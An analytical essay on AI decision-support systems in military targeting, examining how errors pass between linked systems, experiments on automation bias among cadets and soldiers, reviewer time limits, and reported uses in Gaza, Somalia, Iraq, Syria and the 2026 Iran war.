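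On this account, an organisation exercises control through many people, none of whom needs to know everything. The commander does not have to study the farm herself as long as someone competent has the job of finding out who is in the house. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) questions whether even an operator who directly controls a weapon has meaningful control of it. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) examines meaningful human control in military practice and concludes that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. In her 2018 article, she expects AI to change what people do in targeting and thinks it could increase or reduce their control.

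Working without AI also narrows people's choices. Analysts who had to review all drone video by eye would probably never have reached the film of the mattresses. Ekelhof reports that NATO members found in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. A force in that position mostly reacts to whatever turns up. People also mislabel what they see. According to Holland Michel, decision makers approved an airstrike in Gaza in December 2008 on civilians carrying oxygen tanks because they mistook the tanks for rockets.

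Software might even widen the commander's choices. Holland Michel cites Rasch, Kott and Forbus, who found in 2003 that a tool for developing and evaluating plans cut planning time from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Staff could use some of the time saved to examine more alternatives, including waiting. He also notes that current tools for estimating collateral damage generally give a fixed figure, which staff must recalculate if the situation changes. A tool that updated the figure automatically could warn the commander that people had entered the farmhouse.

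I find this reply convincing as far as it goes. Commanders have never seen everything, so we can't object to AI-DSS merely because they filter information. That leaves open whether a machine filter is as easy to correct as a human one.

### What changes when the filter is a machine

A commander can question her staff, which is probably the most important difference between staff and software. She can ask the analyst how sure he is, what else the object might be and what he left out, and he may then look at the photograph again. This does not always work, since staff may hide their doubts from a superior who wants targets. Software can answer only some of these questions. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir says that MetaConstellation lets users ask for clarification of its outputs in plain language. But a language model that has received only the label chosen for an object cannot report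 that another label scored almost as high.

Opacity adds to the difficulty, because often nobody can state the rule that a machine-learning model applies. Holland Michel treats each of a model's millions of parameters as a small assumption about what the data mean, and says that people have struggled to explain such models understandably without oversimplifying. People cannot fully explain how they recognise a howitzer either, but a staff officer could normally give a reason for each step of a plan, so opacity probably matters more when a machine recommends one.

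A machine filter also works on a much larger scale, and its errors are more uniform. An analyst who confuses harvesters with howitzers affects only the targets that analyst reviews, while a model with the same fault may repeat it at every farm and in every unit that uses the model. Ten analysts would be less likely to all make that mistake, and a disagreement between them could reveal it. Developers can correct a uniform error everywhere at once, but someone has to discover it first, and staff who always see the same answer have little reason to check it.

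Software can propose targets faster than people can examine them. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between situations where time is inherently short, such as a missile attack, and those where commanders create the shortage by expecting reviewers to keep up with the software. Partly for this reason, they want the demand for meaningful human control to cover decision support as well as autonomous weapons.

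Faster analysis may not give people more time to think. In nuclear early warning, where a missile may arrive in less than 30 minutes, Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking an AI system's alarm could use up all the time the system had saved. Holland Michel similarly notes that estimates that linked systems could cut target analysis from hours to minutes assume people need no longer than before to validate the output. If forty proposals reach a headquarters in the time that four used to take, each gets a tenth of the attention unless the headquarters adds reviewers or lets some proposals wait.

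## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they find errors when they look. In the invented example with shared data, systems A and B passed on 81 true flags and 297 false ones, so 21 percent of the flags were right. If a reviewer keeps 95 percent of the true flags and rejects 80 percent of the false ones, 77 true flags and 59 false ones remain, and 56 percent are right. If a laxer reviewer keeps as many true flags but rejects only 20 percent of the false ones, 238 false flags remain, and about 24 percent of the remaining flags are right, which is barely better than before the review even though a person examined every flag.

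A useful reviewer has to tell true flags from false ones, and the number of rejections does not measure that ability. Someone who rejected half the flags by tossing a coin would leave about 40 true and 149 false ones, so the share of true flags would still be 21 percent. There would be fewer mistaken strikes, but only because there would be fewer strikes overall.

Psychologists study two opposite errors that people make when reviewing a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output even when other available information contradicts it, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound advice from a machine. The same person can show both in different cases, so less of one does not necessarily mean more of the other.

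### Experiments with aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a short guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer in each. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and respondents could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the advice was correct. They also described some advisers as extensively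 tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

Respondents switched after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated a 20 percent chance of switching for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

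Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time when the adviser was an AI, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. This is partly sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more reason to take advice. The advice also helped some respondents. Among those with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using an algorithm's corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

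*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare future officers with people from the earlier survey. In May 2025, 236 of 529 invited cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the task. They were compared with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the AI's answer against the guide.

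Across all trials, including those in which the AI gave correct advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

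The results for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, both groups rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which seems implausible for an easy task. The analysis probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes selecting rounds in which it disagreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there would be about 519 advice trials in total, and the analysis has 516. A cadet whose correct answer the AI confirmed would then count as having rejected advice because she did not switch.

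The same problem would affect the automation bias figures. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same one, sticking with it would count as resisting bad advice. This matters for targeting because an AI answer that matches an analyst's mistake gives the analyst no reason to look again.

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is still encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused it. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison holds because identifying the aircraft takes no knowledge of AI. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with the public's 52 percent, although the adjusted estimate accounts for this.

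The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate under both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing displayed uncertainty, but the description applied to the adviser in general, so cadets could not use it to tell which answers were doubtful, as they could with a well-calibrated confidence score.

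### Military users in Australia and Israel

An Australian experiment found no sign that AI labels influenced officers in training. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes the experiment, which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran with 81 trainees in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a phone or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels like those that object-recognition software produces.

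Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. In one set of clips, they did worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so accurate labels could have prevented some errors. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes more than the software. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

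The trainees could see the person for themselves, just as the analyst can open the photograph of the harvester. A commander who receives only the word "artillery" cannot see the object.

Israeli researchers Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and studied strike approvals in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but that the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.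 He reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends, but it doesn't show whether they catch the machine's errors. Approval rates show which source people trust, and a group can approve fewer strikes without getting better at telling good ones from bad. The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Extra detail can help by persuading people to approve a sound strike, but it can also make a mistaken strike look well founded, which is dangerous. However, the abstract reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations, which suggests that they did more than persuade.

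Real reviewers may also face incentives that are hard to reproduce in a survey. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that a commander who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may look negligent, while one who follows it can say he used the most advanced tool available. The West Point cadets had much less at stake, since they earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course total for completing the survey.

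### What experiments with a single system leave out

Each of these experiments gave people one machine output at a time, or one layer of labels, about one case, and none of them linked systems. The tests of chained language models described earlier linked systems and measured errors in the software's output, but no human reviewers checked it. Together, these studies do not show how well a person corrects an error that has already passed through several systems.

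In the aircraft experiments, respondents gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had an independent judgement to compare with it. An analyst using detection software usually sees the label and the image together. In linked systems, people later in the process may receive a label without the image, after two systems and an analyst have accepted it. The adjusted West Point estimate therefore does not show that reviewers would reject 92 percent of false flags.

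The experiments also mostly concerned errors that people could see. An article on AI and command in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, where the alternatives are present but the commander gives them too little weight, from workflows that narrow the options before the commander knows there is a choice. In the farm example, even an unbiased reviewer would miss the family in the farmhouse if nobody had passed on the video of the mattresses, and training against automation bias would not change that. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because respondents could change an answer only after an adviser had made a recommendation.

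Accuracy can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, a large share of the advice was wrong, so respondents had good reason to stay suspicious. An armed force would hope to use a much more accurate system, and people reviewing that system's proposals might approve hundreds of correct ones between errors. A high rate of catching errors in a short test may not last under those conditions.

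### Adding a second reviewer

Requiring two people to approve each target helps less if the second person makes the same mistakes as the first, just as system B was less useful if its errors were not independent of A's.

Suppose a colleague checks the 77 true and 59 false flags that the careful reviewer kept. If the colleague is equally skilled and makes independent errors, 73 true and 12 false flags remain, and 86 percent are right. Suppose instead that the colleague looks at the same screen and knows that the careful reviewer has approved every flag. If the colleague then confirms 99 percent of the true flags and 90 percent of the false ones, which are invented but plausible rates, about 76 true and 53 false flags remain, and only 59 percent are right.

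| Who has checked the flags | True flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems A and B only | 81 | 297 | 21 percent |
| A lax reviewer | 77 | 238 | 24 percent |
| A careful reviewer | 77 | 59 | 56 percent |
| A careful reviewer and a colleague who knows of the approval | 76 | 53 | 59 percent |
| A careful reviewer and an independent colleague | 73 | 12 | 86 percent |

A colleague who uses the same screen is unlikely to catch many of the remaining errors, for two reasons. First, both people lack the same information. If the display does not show that "farm machinery" scored almost as high as "artillery", neither can act on it. Second, the false flags that the careful reviewer kept are likely to be the most convincing ones. Knowing about the earlier approval makes this worse, because the colleague may treat it as further evidence even though it was based on the same picture.

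Many countries have two people read each breast cancer screening X-ray, so screening provides data on what happens when one person checks another's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed data from 1,119,191 women at 43 centres in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. A third person settled disagreements in this trial, so if the second reader just went along with the first, the third would not have seen the case.

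The overall effect was modest. The odds of recall were about 8 percent lower when the second reader could not see the first decision. Of the women recalled, 22.1 percent had cancer when the readings were independent and 20.6 percent when they were not. There was no clear difference in the number of cancers found.

Independent second readings find cases that a single reader misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which a second reader who did not know the first result raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings. The recall rate also rose, from 3.0 to 3.6 percent, so more healthy women had further tests.

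Both readers in a screening programme examine the original image, and later tests usually show who was right. Targeting reviewers may have only a summary, and may never learn whether they were right about a building that was destroyed. The screening studies therefore probably show how double review performs under fairly favourable conditions.

As with software, a different source of information can help more than repeating the same check. In the case of the farm, someone who had watched the recent drone video would be more useful than a third officer checking the coordinates.

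### Time as capacity

Even a careful reviewer needs time, and a headquarters has a limited amount. If 1,000 target nominations arrive each day and 20 reviewers work eight hours each, the reviewers have 9,600 minutes in total, or 9.6 minutes per nomination. If every nomination needs three separate reviews, each review gets 3.2 minutes. These figures assume that nobody takes a break or attends a meeting, and that all nominations take equally long.

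In 9.6 minutes, a reviewer could open the photograph of the farm and compare its position with that of the intercepted radio signal, but she could not watch two days of drone video to find the people carrying mattresses. Requiring three reviews might even reduce the chance of finding them, if three quick looks replace one fairly thorough one.

If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the same 20 people can complete 320 a day, leaving 680 nominations unreviewed. Delay is a military disadvantage if one of those targets is a gun about to fire, but Shereshevsky points out that armed forces have no general legal duty to attack every lawful target. The ICRC adds that slowing down to allow "tactical patience" is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

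A figure of 1,000 a day is high but not fanciful. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and cites an estimate from CSIS of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. At 500 cases a day, the 20 reviewers would have 19.2 minutes for each, or 6.4 for each of three reviews. These are counts of targets struck, and reviewers also have to examine the nominations they reject. On the other hand, staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so the number of strikes in a day does not show how long anyone spent on each. (Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers in Gaza had only seconds were probably wrong.)

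The US Army has aimed for a much faster pace. Its goal for Maven was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Many tactical decisions are minor, so this does not mean that a strike would be approved in 72 seconds, but it leaves little time for cases that turn out to be difficult.

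Faster software also makes human review a larger share of the total time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions, but that AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. If an analysis that took three hours now takes ten seconds, a 20-minute review becomes the main delay, and commanders have a new reason to shorten it.

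Shereshevsky sees the volume of targets as a risk even if reviewers make no mistakes. To illustrate, he compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Slow staff work used to limit how much a force could destroy. Without that limit, a war could become much more destructive even if every strike were lawful. This part of his argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether a force without AI would have destroyed less.

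### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known figure for the staff time linked systems can save comes from XVIII Airborne Corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022, 20 people there did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first test of Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an analysis of Maven in 2024.

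The comparison is with the cell that handled time-critical targets in 2003, a demanding standard because that cell was widely considered the most efficient in US military history, according to Army Times' account of the analysis. Probasco describes how the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance also attributes the result to exercises. But the 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who could hide, deceive and shoot back.

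The two teams worked nineteen years apart, and the figures do not show how much of the saving came from AI. Some of it probably came from merging data that people previously had to collect from separate terminals, which ordinary software can also do. Many of the jobs in the staff of 2,000 may also have since moved to other units or to contractors, and a fair comparison would have to count the people who now do them.

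People sometimes repeat the claim in a stronger form. Kahn and colleagues, for example, describe a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's figures are for the number of people needed, and a hundredfold reduction in staff does not necessarily reduce the time by as much.

The comparison also concerns efficiency, so it cannot show whether the smaller team made more or fewer errors. It may have made fewer, since the 2024 analysis, according to Army Times, described the manual process as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error. But a smaller staff also makes fewer of the informal checks that come with copying entries by hand. To find out, researchers would have to give both kinds of team the same cases, include some known mistakes and count how many each team caught.

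### Whether saved time goes to difficult cases

Supporters of AI-DSS can reply that savings on this scale would provide enough people to review nominations properly. Moving 100 of the 1,980 people saved to reviewing would give a headquarters 120 reviewers. With 1,000 nominations a day, each case would get almost 58 minutes, or about 19 minutes for each of three reviews. On this view, a shortage of review time results from how commanders use the people saved and is not an inevitable effect of the software.

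Faster routine work could help even without more reviewers. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 nominations are straightforward and need three minutes each. The original 20 reviewers would then have 36 minutes for each of the other 200. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that people will hand over technical details and spend more time on questions such as compliance with international humanitarian law, but says this would happen "in a perfect world".

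The arithmetic holds only if someone can tell which cases are difficult. The harvester would probably be sorted into the straightforward group, since it has a clear label, a high rank and a low collateral damage estimate. If software sorts the cases using the same outputs that contain the error, reviewers will spend their extra time on other targets. Sorting would work better if it used information independent of those outputs, such as the age of the last drone footage or disagreement between sensors.

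There is good evidence that software saves time, but much less about how staff use that time. The planning tool in the 2003 study cited earlier gave staff time to examine more alternatives, but the study did not show that they did so. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI-DSS to speed up ammunition resupply and air planning while maintaining quality and human judgement, but nobody has yet built the tools they describe. In the 1997 field studies of automatic target recognition mentioned earlier, the software tended to increase operators' workload, though today's software is far better, so this may no longer hold.

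## What is known from recent wars

Recent wars are the only setting in which people have reviewed the output of linked targeting systems under real conditions, but armed forces publish little about individual strikes. A useful account of a war would identify which systems were used, whether one fed another, what people reviewed and what harm the combination caused. Few sources cover all of this, and their evidence is not equally strong. Official findings usually rest on records that outsiders never see. Named officials can be held to what they say, but they often have a policy to defend. Anonymous witnesses are harder to check but may be the only people willing to describe how staff used a system.

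### The sequence reported in Gaza

Three Israeli systems are known by their code names. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy tracks selected people and alerts staff when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home.

Israeli commanders have spoken publicly about faster target production. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until early 2023, told the news site Ynet that a new system had produced 100 targets in one day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas staff had previously found about 50 in a year. He said the military attacked about half of the 100.

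Accounts of Lavender and Where's Daddy depend mainly on *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described how the military used the systems in the first months of the war. They said that, at its peak, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. For low-ranking suspects, they described the following sequence.

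| Step | What the software reportedly produced | What people reportedly checked |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A score for each person, and a list of those above a threshold | About 20 seconds per name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man |
| Where's Daddy | An alert when a listed person entered the family home | Officers chose which names to load |
| Occupancy estimate | The number of civilians likely to be in the house | Whether the number was within the limit, reportedly 15 or 20 for a junior militant |
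| Strike | Nothing new | Sometimes nothing, even if hours had passed since the alert |

Abraham describes no exchange between the Gospel and Lavender, so the two systems seem to have produced targets separately.

According to the officers, Lavender's output reached Where's Daddy only when a person transferred it. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The transfer was formally a point of review, since he could have left any name out, but choosing names to keep up the number of strikes is different from checking whether each person was a militant.

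The officers also described mistakes that passed along the chain. A suspect might give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the military would then bomb the new owner at home with his family. One officer said this happened often. Human Rights Watch's 2024 *Questions and Answers* on Israel's digital tools in Gaza describes Where's Daddy as using mobile phone locations. If the same phone was used both to mark a man as a suspect and to locate him, both systems would identify the wrong man after it changed hands, and the match would be false corroboration. The shared phone data are an inference from two separate accounts.

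The occupancy estimate could add a further error. If a house normally held ten people and half of the neighbourhood's residents had left, the program estimated that five remained. In December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, The New York Times described a similar, crude model that estimated the number of civilians from phone use across a neighbourhood, without close surveillance of the building. A family that had taken in relatives, or whose phones had no power, could easily be larger than the estimate.

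Abraham's sources said the military approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 percent of them correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list had no link to an armed group. But the list does not show who was struck, and its accuracy would have changed whenever officers moved the threshold. The 90 percent figure also depends on who counted as a militant. One source said developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked some of these errors as correct.

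At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts. However, the officer who gave the 20-second figure spoke of the time he spent "at this stage", so it may cover only the first check and not the whole process before a strike.

### What the Israeli military and later researchers dispute

The Israeli military disputes accounts of what Lavender does. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. The military also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

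Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier talk by an Israeli officer. In February 2023 a colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at Tel Aviv University about using known members of a militant group to find unknown ones. According to the Guardian, he described software that ranked people by their similarity to known members and said his unit had used it in 2021. He also said that intelligence officers made the decisions, which agrees with the official account. The talk therefore supports the claim that Israel used predictive software on people, but not the claim that officers merely approved its results.

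Later research has mostly challenged the account of how strikes were reviewed. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds, and the Israeli experiments on strike approval found algorithm aversion. But neither study observed reviewers during the war. Anonymous officers' accounts of the review times still conflict with an official denial, and outsiders would need the system's logs to settle the dispute.

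The rules for approving strikes, rather than the software, may also explain much of the harm. The New York Times found that on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, Israeli commanders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians. A force that followed this order using target lists made entirely by hand would also have killed many civilians, but it probably could not have produced as many targets. The order and the software may therefore have increased each other's effect.

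The killing of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, on 31 October 2023 shows how AI can contribute to a strike without any cascade. The New York Times reported in 2025, citing American and Israeli officials, that an AI audio tool had helped find his approximate location from his phone calls. Israel then bombed the area, killing Biari and more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm. The tool apparently led to the right man, and the civilians died because commanders chose to attack a crowded area with only a rough location.

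The anonymous testimony about Gaza describes a real chain of systems and plausible ways for errors to pass along it. Nobody has published the complete record of a single strike, from the first score to the bomb, so the number of deaths caused by the links between the systems is unknown.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept jointly published an analysis of one of Project Maven's first deployments. The Airwars version draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reported that the algorithms arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase that US special forces used. Developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known war zones such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

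The main finding of the analysis, published in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is that civilian deaths increased after Maven's arrival. The analysis also found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. To show that Maven caused the increase in deaths, researchers would have to rule out whatever else changed in the same period.

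The rules on who could be attacked had changed nine months earlier. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The White House would not confirm the change, but Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically".

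The number of strikes also rose before Maven arrived. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) counted 18 announced strikes by that November, more than four times the yearly average since 2010. Fourteen of them had come since August, a rate of at least four a month. US Africa Command later gave totals of 35 strikes for 2017 and 47 for 2018, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The 2018 figure works out at just under four a month. So in Maven's first full year, US forces struck Somalia about as often as they had in the autumn before it arrived. (The two counts for 2017 are far apart. Either many strikes came in the last weeks of the year, or the command later counted some that it had not announced.)

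The pace then rose sharply, with 28 strikes by March 2019. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, but so may the looser rules or the extra drones that became available as the Islamic State lost its territory in Iraq and Syria. Dividing civilian deaths by the number of strikes would remove the effect of the higher pace, but it would not separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, which can also make each strike more dangerous.

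The casualty figures are disputed. In 2019 Amnesty International rejected the US position that its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians. Africa Command replied that the armed group al-Shabaab benefited from such allegations, had used old or doctored footage, and had coerced local people into making false claims. Experts told The Intercept that relaxed targeting standards could lead the US to count more dead civilians as combatants. Official figures could then show little or no rise in civilian deaths even if the real number had risen.

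A better comparison would separate the strikes that Maven assisted from those it did not. Shabibi notes that the number of assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Without such records for Somalia, researchers can compare periods but not individual strikes. They also cannot tell from the timing of Maven's arrival whether its detections fed another AI system. The Somali case is therefore evidence that AI use coincided with greater harm, but it provides little evidence about linked AI systems.

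### Iraq and Syria

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, US forces attacked a vehicle that Maven had flagged. A man named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

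Most US surveillance was aimed at al-Baghdadi's compound 300 metres away, so the commander may have had few other views of the vehicle. Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not show who was in it. If Barakat's account is true, someone made the fatal mistake of treating a moving vehicle near the raid as hostile. The public account mentions only one AI system, so this is another case of AI use without a known cascade.

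By 2024, US Central Command was using Maven in larger operations. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that February that computer vision had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore also said that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI before it went to the next step. In exercises, the command had tried software that recommended plans of attack and weapons, and found that it often did worse than people.

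This is one of the few statements by a named official about what happens between systems, and it goes against the claim that US targeting already ran as an automatic chain. It does not show how much each person could see or how long each check took. It also describes practice two years before the war with Iran, when Central Command struck more than ten times as many targets in a day.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

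The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets struck grew from over 1,000 on the first day to 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

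Maven may have "supported" a strike by detecting the target in an image, ranking it or proposing the weapon. It may also have only displayed a target that analysts had found years earlier and sent the approval to the next headquarters. A count of supported strikes therefore shows how widely US forces used Maven but not how much it influenced the choice of targets.

In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), said that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Stanley also reported that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily consumption of AI data eightfold. Synchronising means getting different headquarters to work from the same plan, so the saving may have come largely from eliminating unnecessary waiting and copying. Stanley did not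 say in the testimony whether reviewers had more or less time for each target.

Officials have also said repeatedly that people make the decisions, as Admiral Cooper did in March. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that there was a human in the loop. Both spoke on the record and have access to classified briefings. But *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, the NOTUS report that quotes Wittman, found that leaders of the defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. A legislator can be confident that a person approves each strike and still know little about what that person sees.

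Witnesses made a related point to Congress in September, saying that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was expert opinion about a risk and did not establish what reviewers did in any particular strike.

O'Connor reports that former officials think the systems largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If they are right, the Iran case is weak evidence for error cascades but better evidence that linking systems can reduce people's role in the decision. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces were using the systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks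 leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Neither he nor the other former officials had to account for a specific strike, so their views are best treated as informed judgement.

### The strikes on Minab and Lamerd

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, and Iranian officials later said more than 175 had died. Reuters (2026) reported on 5 March that US military investigators believed US forces were responsible.

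The most detailed official finding comes from a fact-finding mission of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) describes the mission's report, which drew on interviews with 73 people. The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". It rejected claims that the missile had gone astray or that the school was damaged by an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

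If the strike was a mistake, this finding means the error probably occurred before launch, because a Tomahawk missile flies to coordinates that someone gives it. An old record might have listed the school as part of the compound, or an analyst or a detection model might have misidentified the building. A correct entry on a no-strike list might also have failed to reach the planners. Each of these errors could have occurred with or without AI, and investigators cannot tell from the point of impact alone which one did.

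The mission also investigated a second attack, in Lamerd, on the same day. It found that US Precision Strike Missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, both of which it considered clearly identifiable. US Central Command denies responsibility. The mission reported that the two strikes together killed at least 178 civilians, and it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that both strikes were war crimes. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and the report does not bind any government.

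The Pentagon can best determine what part AI played, if any, because it holds the target records and can question the staff. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it has not released the results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

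A Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab school strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The developer knows such systems well, but this is an inference from outside the US targeting process. The strike could turn out to be the first documented case of an error that passed through linked AI systems and killed many people, or it could equally be the result of an outdated entry that any staff might have missed.

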